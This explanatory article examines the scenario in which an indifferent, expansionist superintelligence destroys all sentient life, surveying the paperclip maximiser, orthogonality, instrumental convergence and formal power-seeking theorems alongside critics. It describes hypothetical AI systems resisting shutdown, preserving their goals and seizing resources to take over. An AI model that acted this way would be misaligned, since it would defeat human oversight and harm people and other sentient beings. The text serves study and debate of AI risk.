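# Existential risk scenarios in which an expansionist AI eliminates all sentient life

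## What does the scenario claim?

An expansionist AI is one that keeps acquiring matter, energy and territory because having more helps it achieve its goals. No such system exists today. Some researchers worry that a future one could become far more capable than people, give no weight to whether anyone lives, and take over the land, materials and sunlight that living things depend on. Humans and other animals would then die as a side effect, either because they were in the way or because they had lost what they needed to survive.

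The scenario is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, which lets people test each step and look for places to intervene. Most warnings about AI concern people losing control over machines, or people dying. This scenario makes a stronger claim, since it ends in the death of every being that can feel. It does not assume that the AI hates anyone.

### The terms

Sentient beings can feel, so things can go well or badly for them. Humans and many other animals are sentient, and some machines might be too. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by philosopher Nick Bostrom and Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, outlines how people might assess whether an AI has moral status.

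A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. On this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no single person can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect and they do worse than an individual in many fields.

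A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. It is not necessarily dangerous, because the unintended goal could be modest or harmless. The scenario requires a misaligned AI that is indifferent, meaning that it gives no weight, for or against, to whether sentient beings live. Such an AI would treat a forest, a city and a gravel pit alike, as places that contain certain materials, whereas a hostile AI would go out of its way to hunt down survivors.

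The theory rests mostly on two theses, which Bostrom (2012) put in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argued that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral truths, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty makes such truths motivate people. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that engineers are likely to build any particular kind.

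Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Bostrom discussed five of them: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. If this claim and the orthogonality thesis (that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal) are both right, a highly intelligent agent won't necessarily be kind, and it may cause harm even if its goal sounds harmless.

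### The argument in six premises

1. Resources serve almost any goal. Whatever an AI pursues, more matter, energy and space usually let it achieve more.
2. The AI's goals are indifferent to sentient beings and unbounded. An unbounded goal is one that more resources can always serve a little better, so the AI never has enough.
3. The AI gains power that nobody can check.
4. Expansion on the scale that such power allows is lethal to the living things in its path.
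5. Nothing makes it worthwhile for the AI to spare anyone.
6. The same holds for every sentient being, and not only for humans.

Conclusion: the AI's expansion eliminates all the sentient life it can reach.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a version with two premises, one about how powerful AI systems will become and one about what powerful systems would do to humanity. Yudkowsky once broke the argument into separate statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point, and readily granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". A finer division lets two people who disagree about the conclusion find out which statements they disagree about.

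The conclusion requires all six premises to be true, so it can be much less probable than any one of them. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is about 26 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is below 2 per cent. The probabilities assigned to the premises here are only illustrative. A low result would not show that AI is safe, because AI could kill people in ways that do not depend on these premises.

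Someone can also doubt one premise and accept the rest, and the outcome they should expect depends on which one they doubt. If the AI's goals are bounded, it stops expanding at some point, perhaps well before it does harm. If people can still restrain the AI, they can shut it down even if it would otherwise have been deadly. If expansion is less destructive than the argument assumes, industry could grow in space while life on Earth continues. If the AI has even a weak reason to keep people alive, it may rule the world but leave humans a small part of it. And if the argument holds for humans but not for some other sentient beings, humans die out but those beings survive.

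Critics have doubted different parts of the scenario. A Lawfare review of the best-known recent book on the subject lists three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first concerns the AI's goals, and the second concerns unchecked power. The third could affect both, since people may or may not learn from weaker systems how to control stronger ones.

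### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team might create it by making a bad mistake in designing its goal system. The machine then converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories.

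The story contains all six premises. Steel, electricity and land all help the machine make paperclips. No number of paperclips is enough to satisfy its goal, which gives no weight to human lives. The machine out-plans anyone who tries to switch it off. A planet covered in factories has no room for farms or forests. The machine could make more paperclips from the materials and space a person takes up than that person would contribute alive, and the same is true of a cow, a whale or a creature on another world.

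According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom thought that people picture a superintelligence as an especially clever human. He meant the paperclip example to correct this. The machine has no malice, and its goal is plainly neither noble nor wicked. It also doesn't need an inner life, since a machine that feels nothing can still plan and build. Bostrom left open whether an artificial mind would have an inner life, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the belief that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat.

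Bostrom has presented the story as a stand-in for a wide class of failures, not as a prediction that anyone will build this particular machine. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a community wiki entry, paperclips suited this purpose because they carry so little danger or emotion. The entry credits Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea, on a mailing list. It also notes that many readers took the story to be about an AI whose makers told it to produce paperclips, and drew the lesson that instructions should be worded carefully. Yudkowsky has since said the intended lesson was that people give the AI one goal and its internal processes produce a different one, which looks arbitrary to them. The entry therefore now uses the term "squiggles", meaning tiny shapes of no value to anyone. Bostrom's version, in which the mistake is in the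 design of the goal system, is closer to the popular reading.

On either reading, the example assumes a single, unbounded, indifferent goal and describes what would follow. It is not evidence that real AI systems will have such goals.

### How the idea developed

A few years after the paperclip example, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He used the word for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper in March 2008, he warned that even a chess-playing robot could end up stealing resources and resisting shutdown unless its makers took great care (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

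The best-known wording of the point about malice dates from the same year. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that human bodies consist of atoms which it can use for something else. This describes an AI that is indifferent to people and has a use for their matter, but gives no reason to expect either.

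In a 2012 paper, Bostrom combined the two theses and concluded that humans might threaten such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". Later retellings often omit the paper's reservations. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources, and an agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic questions that Bostrom said nobody yet fully understood. His book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to general readers in 2014.

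Before 2023, most of the discussion had been about humanity. That year Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published *But why would the AI kill us?*, which set out to explain why a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life originating on Earth. Soares argued that the AI could use the energy in the biosphere, that capturing the sun's output would freeze whatever was left, and that humanity might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. When questioned in the comments, Soares agreed that these points are not enough without a further argument that the AI would be indifferent in the first place. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that sparing people would take so little of such a system's resources that even a tiny preference either way would decide whether it did so.

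Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). Its story of a superintelligence taking over ends with the oceans boiled and stars dismantled for fuel. On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call this ending their best guess at what physics permits. They concede that the specific technologies are speculative but think it very likely that the effects would reach beyond one planet, a kind of claim that was never part of the paperclip story.

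### Four outcomes that writers run together

Discussions of AI catastrophe move easily among four different results.

| Outcome | What it means | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will | Possibly everyone, alive but powerless |
| Human extinction | Every human dies | Other animals, plants and microbes |
| End of all life on Earth | Every organism on the planet dies, down to the microbes | Life elsewhere, and any machines that can feel |
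| End of all sentience | Every being that can feel dies | Plants, microbes and machines that feel nothing |

These four outcomes do not form a single scale of severity, because some can happen without the others. Sentience could end while life continued, if bacteria deep in the rock outlasted every creature capable of suffering. An AI that sterilised the Earth might itself be able to feel, in which case sentience would survive. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a takeover that killed nobody could qualify.

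Papers on AI risk often group human extinction with less severe outcomes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the label "AGI takeover catastrophe" for humanity losing control of its future, for humans losing the capacity to lead flourishing lives, and for human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.) *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, condenses fourteen chains of reasoning from twelve speakers into one sequence that ends in "extinction or catastrophic harm". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) is more careful in its summary of the pessimists' view, in which the end of human civilisation is almost certain once a superintelligence escapes control and diverts resources from human use, but the end of all human life is only likely.

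Extinction can be much less likely than an AI takeover. One commenter on Soares's post estimated that a misaligned AI that had already taken over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-in-three chance of killing everyone. Together, these estimates imply roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. The commenter called the numbers extremely rough and later judged both mass death and extinction notably less likely.

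Fewer writers take a position on whether all other sentient life would die out along with humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but this prediction does not cover other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares do care about them, and in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they profess "broad cosmopolitan values" and expect AI to fulfil none of those values. But an argument that an AI would kill all humans because they might build a rival to it does not apply to whales, which cannot build one. The case that whales would die out has to rest on what the AI's expansion would do to their habitat.

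## Why would a machine with almost any goal want more resources?

The scenario's first premise is that more matter, energy and space help with almost any goal. Energy runs computers and motors, and matter can be made into processors, factories, space probes or defences. These are as useful to a machine that calculates digits of pi as they are to the paperclip maximiser. Such a machine "wants" resources only in the sense that it picks actions by their expected results, and gaining resources tends to improve those results.

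Omohundro and Bostrom made this case without mathematics. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises Omohundro's argument that a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will best serve its goal will gather resources whenever it predicts that they will help, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Bostrom argued that means such as gathering resources would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". In *Superintelligence* he applied this to the pi-calculating machine, which would in many situations have reason to "acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

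Bostrom's wording runs together claims of different strength:

- **Usefulness:** more resources would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of agents will actually try to get more resources.
- **Unlimited pursuit:** they will do so without limit and at the expense of others.

The philosopher David Thorstad draws nearly the same distinctions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, and people who do pursue money rarely try to take over the world. The extinction scenario requires an AI that pursues resources without limit, which is much harder to establish than that resources would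 be useful to it.

Some critics reply that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that people might foresee that a capable machine will gather resources without foreseeing how, just as someone playing a far stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict with confidence that it will win. A community wiki entry, *Instrumental convergence*, adds that agents' methods become more alike as the agents become more skilled, as two strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way. But both engines are trying to win at chess, so the comparison gives more support to the idea that skill removes individual quirks than to the idea that agents with different goals will use the same means.

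### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test the informal argument and answer particular objections. The physicist Frank Tipler had asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Other writers expected intelligent machines to treat people well because cooperation and trade are useful too.

The model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every state the region could be in, whether the region contains a city or a crater.

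The two researchers' central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that produces resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the agent can start on it without disrupting its best plan elsewhere, then carrying it out is at least as good as not doing so. If the resources gained would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, every one of its best plans involves taking resources from that region.

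Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let *u* be the best total score it could achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, *U* the total it could achieve elsewhere with them, and *d* the largest difference that the region's own state could make to its score. The agent takes from the region whenever *U* is greater than *u* + *d*, that is, whenever the resources would add more to its score elsewhere than the région's own state could change it.

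In an example with invented numbers, an agent scores one point for every machine it builds in an empty desert, and each machine takes one unit of energy. The agent starts with 10 units. The forests and fields of an inhabited valley hold another 6, and extracting that energy kills everyone who lives there. The agent must take all 6 units or none.

| Situation | Score if it leaves the valley alone | Score if it strips the valley | Best plan |
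|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent; extraction costs nothing | 10 | 16 | Strip |
| Indifferent; extraction costs 2 units | 10 | 14 | Strip |
| Indifferent; extraction costs 7 units | 10 | 9 | Leave |
| Values the living valley at 3 points; extraction costs 2 | 13 | 14 | Strip |
| Values the living valley at 5 points; extraction costs 2 | 15 | 14 | Leave |
| Indifferent, but gains 5 units by trading with the inhabitants; extraction costs 2 | 15 | 14 | Leave |
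| Indifferent, with 1,000 more units free elsewhere; extraction costs 2 | 1,010 | 1,014 | Strip |

The agent leaves the valley alone if extraction uses more resources than it yields, if the agent places enough value on the valley staying alive, or if it gains more by trade than by force. Abundant energy elsewhere makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to the agent's score whether or not the agent takes the valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this answer to Tipler, and it assumes that the agent can always use one more unit of energy. If the desert had room for only 10 machines, the valley's energy would be worth nothing to the agent, and even a tiny disadvantage to taking it would be reason enough to leave the valley alone.

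They accept that a machine will trade and cooperate with people while that is the easiest way to get resources, but they expect this to last only as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A far stronger machine could lose very little by taking resources by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a machine would use up more resources collecting the energy in sunlight and living things than it would gain, since humans already get a surplus from the biosphere. They point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy. That is about ten days of sunlight, so over any longer period the land would yield more energy from sunlight than from the organisms on it. They don't estimate how many resources the collection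 would take, which would depend on the machine's technology and on how well people could resist.

Their own illustration, the Bit Universe, is more extreme than the valley. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If the inhabited region counts for nothing and the other regions have enough 0s left to change into 1s, the agent burns every cell in the inhabited region, or all but one.

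An agent that gives the inhabited region some weight will still alter it. The agent turns cells there into 1s and burns others for energy until at most one 0 remains, which is fine for the inhabitants only if they happen to want 1s. The agent in the valley example valued the valley as a living place, but one that cared just as strongly about covering it in solar panels would destroy it to do so.

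The theorems prove only that the agent takes something from a region, which could be the output of a single solar panel. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips nearly everything because it loses nothing by burning a cell and can almost always use another unit of energy. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, and it treats any other agents as part of the environment, with no plans of their own. Within those limits, it supports the claims that resources are useful and that the agent would pursue them. It supports unlimited pursuit only if the agent is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to what happens in a region and loses little by taking what it wants.

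### Which actions do most goals favour?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed indifference and worked out what follows. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues instead asked which actions tend to be best across all possible goals.

They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ close to 1 cares mainly about the long run.

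Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V* is the total reward an optimal policy would earn starting from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

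There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They say that action A is better than action B for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start from, A is better under at least as many of the shuffled versions as B is.

In a simplified version of their main example, a patient robot stands at a fork with three branches. One branch switches the robot off for good, which counts as one resting place. The left branch leads to a room with two places where the robot could stay forever, and the right branch leads to a room with three. Six different rewards can be assigned to the six resting places in 720 ways, and the highest reward is equally likely to land in any of them. Going right is therefore best in 360 arrangements, going left in 240, and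 being switched off in 120. If the rewards are instead independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of a branch is the average value of the highest reward it offers, which is 3/4 for the right branch, 2/3 for the left and 1/2 for being switched off.

The general proof swaps rewards instead of counting arrangements. If a reward function makes being switched off better than going right, swapping the reward of the off state with that of any resting place in the right-hand room produces a function that makes going right better. Each reward function that favors being switched off therefore has a matching one that favors going right. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments most reward functions lead a patient, optimal agent to avoid being shut down, because shutdown rules out everything else it could have done.

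This result is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around, but they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking disempowers others. Keeping options open can even favour restraint. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase straight away because it cannot undo the damage. Similarly, an agent that had not yet decided what to do with a forest would have some reason not to burn it down today, though this gives it no reason to preserve the forest permanently.

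An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The theorems therefore depend on the structure of the environment and do not follow from the definition of power alone. They support the claim that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but not the claim that they pursue resources without limit.

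### When is it worth getting more?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop, since that would delay the milk. Gallow also rejects the reply that a superintelligence could gather resources with very little sacrifice. He argues that a sacrifice is something the agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about what the agent wants.

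He then tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These can be about anything, including how an outcome comes about, so a pi-calculating machine might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize the planet. In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is gathering resources.

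Gallow did find three biases among agents with random desires. They tend to slightly favour acts that leave less to chance. In an illustration with three acts, the most predictable one is best about 38 per cent of the time, against 33 and 29 per cent for the others. When making a series of choices, they also tend to favour acts that allow more choices later. In many cases they tend to keep their present desires, as Bostrom had thought. Gallow found no general bias towards resources, technology, greater intelligence or even survival. For example, an agent that likes to have further choices might play Russian roulette if surviving a round lets it choose again and the safe option ends the game.

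These results refute the idea that rationality alone drives every possible agent to gather resources. It is less clear how far they apply to a paperclip maximiser. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one outcome from how much it likes any other. That is false for any goal of having more of something. An agent that likes a million paperclips will like a million and one slightly better, and extra energy usually means extra paperclips. The case for gathering resources is therefore much stronger for goals of this kind than for goals chosen at random. But the argument then depends on machines having such goals, and Gallow says that finding out which desires future systems are likely to have will take careful empirical work.

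Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic difficulty. Arguments like Bostrom's rely on the claim that resources promote an agent's goals, so they require an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind can support a dangerous form of convergence. For example, if gathering resources "increases the chances" of success, it must do so compared with some alternative. It might be better than doing nothing but worse than working on the goal directly. The objection weakens the informal argument more than the theorems, because both formal models compare complete plans and pick the best, which doesn't require determining whether a single step promotes the goal.

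Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) have since challenged one of the biases that Gallow accepted. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, we also have less reason to expect a machine to keep gathering resources for one purpose over a very long time.

### From pursuit to unlimited pursuit

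In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad asked whether the two formal models support unlimited pursuit of resources. Of the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, he remarks that everyone already knew that agents who care nothing for humanity would not treat it well, but the argument was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about people.

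The theorem about agents that care does cover some of these. Thorstad replies that it describes a trade-off, and that moral philosophers have long known ways to keep trade-offs from having monstrous results. Designers could forbid certain acts outright, make the agent risk-averse, or have it disregard any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic. He also suggests giving the inhabited region a large weight, but the Bit Universe shows that this is not enough, because the agent would remake the region to suit its own values. The other suggestions are harder to dismiss. If engineers can make them work in a very capable system, the theorems pose no threat, but the theorems do not show whether engineers can.

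Thorstad objects to how Turner and colleagues count states. He imagines designers replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example of the fork, a Dreamland with 10 resting places would contain the highest reward in two thirds of all arrangements. Either a real agent would go there, which gives designers an easy fix, or it would treat counting one sheep as much like counting another. In the second case, the agent judges states by what they are like, so people can't predict its behaviour by counting them.

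This criticism shows that the theorem can't be used to estimate the probability of disaster, because the number of states depends on how someone builds the model, and engineers don't choose reward functions at random. But the criticism doesn't show that a real agent would accept being switched off. An agent with a definite task still has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task otherwise.

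Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney (2025), has since replied to Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He notes that they found a lack of support for convergence but did not try to prove it false. He agrees that the earlier theorems rest on quite specific assumptions about goals and environments, and he tries to improve on them with fewer assumptions. His agents face a branching tree of choices and chance events that leads to a finite set of outcomes. They maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

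Within this framework, Tarsney argues that power, defined in several ways, is a convergent goal. He also proves that no such definition can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, whether an army gives its owner more power than a fortune depends on what the owner wants to do. In many situations, therefore, we can't use convergence to predict what an agent will do unless we know its goals.

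The limit matters less for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would certainly let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, without giving anything up, then no other option could serve its goal better, whatever that goal was. The case for pursuing power is therefore strongest for the agents that people have most reason to fear, and weak for an ordinary system with limited abilities.

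Even this does not show that an agent would pursue resources without limit at others' expense. An agent with absolute power could create a world full of paperclips or one in which everyone flourishes, depending on its final goal. Tarsney's agents also judge actions only by their outcomes. An agent that objected to seizing power would behave differently, unless the seizure itself counted as part of the outcome. Tarsney says he aims to partly vindicate one premise of the argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

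To complete the argument, defenders of the scenario usually add that the agent will be misaligned. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone because of that. The argument works only if the agent gives far too little weight to what happens to people, or cares about them but so little that its other goals outweigh that concern.

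An agent of the latter kind could seem safe for a long time. In the valley example, an agent that valued the living valley at 5 points left it alone, by 15 points to 14. If it then learned to build two machines from each unit of energy, leaving the valley alone would score 25 and stripping it would score 28. The agent would still value the valley at 5 points, but the extra machines it could build by stripping it would be worth 8 points instead of 4. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reason to expect people to build and deploy an agent this badly misaligned. He argues that known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are far milder, and that many involve very simple systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests.

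## What must be true of the machine's goals?

An AI will stop gathering resources at some point unless gathering more continues to serve its goals. The scenario's second premise therefore requires that the AI's goals be unbounded and indifferent to sentient beings, and that they stay that way as it becomes more capable.

### Can a very intelligent machine be indifferent?

The best case for the orthogonality thesis starts from how a planning machine works. One part predicts what would follow from each action, and another part scores the predictions. A chess program gives high scores to positions that are close to a win. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same program searches just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may be irrational,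 but the man could still be brilliant at planning around it, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

This makes an indifferent superintelligence conceivable but doesn't show that one is likely. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that writers defend the claim that it is conceivable and then proceed as if they had shown it to be likely. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to narrow the gap by arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for this in reinforcement learning, where engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at earning it. Some programs trained on video games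 have moved in circles indefinitely because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether engineers have the same freedom with a system that can do a wide range of complex work in the real world. Skills that broad might be learnable only with certain kinds of reward.

Some philosophers think that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that a goal like making paperclips is not worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which covers everything a human mind can do, while the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a fixed goal. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a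 machine with more general intelligence than humans should be able to ask that too.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Believers in the scenario expect it to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it could rob a bank to pay the bribe, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. If the machine can reason about banks, which have nothing to do with the game, Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it should not also reason about what matters more than winning.

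The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine can consider the thought but has no reason to accept it. For an agent that ranks outcomes by games won, "better" just means more wins. Someone could instead define "better" without reference to the agent's goals, for example as more pleasure and less suffering. The machine might then agree that killing everyone would make the world worse and still do it, because improving the world in that sense was never its goal.

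Häggström accepts that moral truth could change the machine's behaviour if three disputed claims were all correct. The claims are that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that knowing them would move the agent to act (moral internalism). Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share smaller.

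Even this combination may not help, because internalism, according to Dung, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists would say that a professor who explains perfectly why cruelty is wrong, but feels no pull to avoid it, has not sincerely judged it to be wrong. They could say the same of a machine that explained why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way would not change what it does.

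A more practical objection, which Dung discusses, draws on the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. This defeats the claim that intelligence must bring concern for others, but not the claim that the training which produces intelligence usually produces some concern as well. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, thought this unlikely without deliberate design, but they wrote long before companies trained machines on vast amounts of human writing.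 Argument alone won't settle the dispute because it is partly about how real systems turn out.

Humanity might not survive even if an AI follows moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives a "decent chance" that AI and humans would agree on values if moral truths exist, but adds that such an AI would follow the true values whether or not its designers liked them. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised, that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Everyone would die, but this catastrophe would differ from the one in the scenario because the universe would be full of feeling.

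### Would the goals stay the same?

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Häggström argues that it will nearly always keep its goal, since a machine that protects ecosystems makes fewer paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them.

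That answer makes stability true by definition. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. Humans seem to change their goals all the time. Häggström suspects that this is because people don't know clearly what they want, whereas Dung suggests that humans and machines may differ in this respect.

A machine can also have good reasons to change its goal. Häggström describes a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. In Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of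 a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it still has. This argument is about what counts as irrational, and it gives little help in predicting a machine that scores each action by how many paperclips it expects to result. Such a machine will give a low score to dropping the paperclip goal when it makes the choice.

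The scenario doesn't need perfectly stable goals either. A machine whose goal drifts from making paperclips to making staples is just as dangerous to people. Häggström pictures an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles on one. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, while the hopeful combination of moral views implies that it could settle on only one. There could also be a moderate number of stable goals, and then the danger would depend on how many of them are indifferent and unbounded and how easily a machine reaches one of those.

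### How much is one more galaxy worth?

"More is better" can mean very different things. Let *R* be the number of galaxies whose matter and energy a machine gets to use, and compare four ways of turning *R* into a score:

- **Linear:** the score is *R*, so every galaxy counts the same.
- **Logarithmic:** the score is ln *R*, so each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69.
- **Capped:** the score is *R* up to 1,000 galaxies and stays at 1,000 after that.
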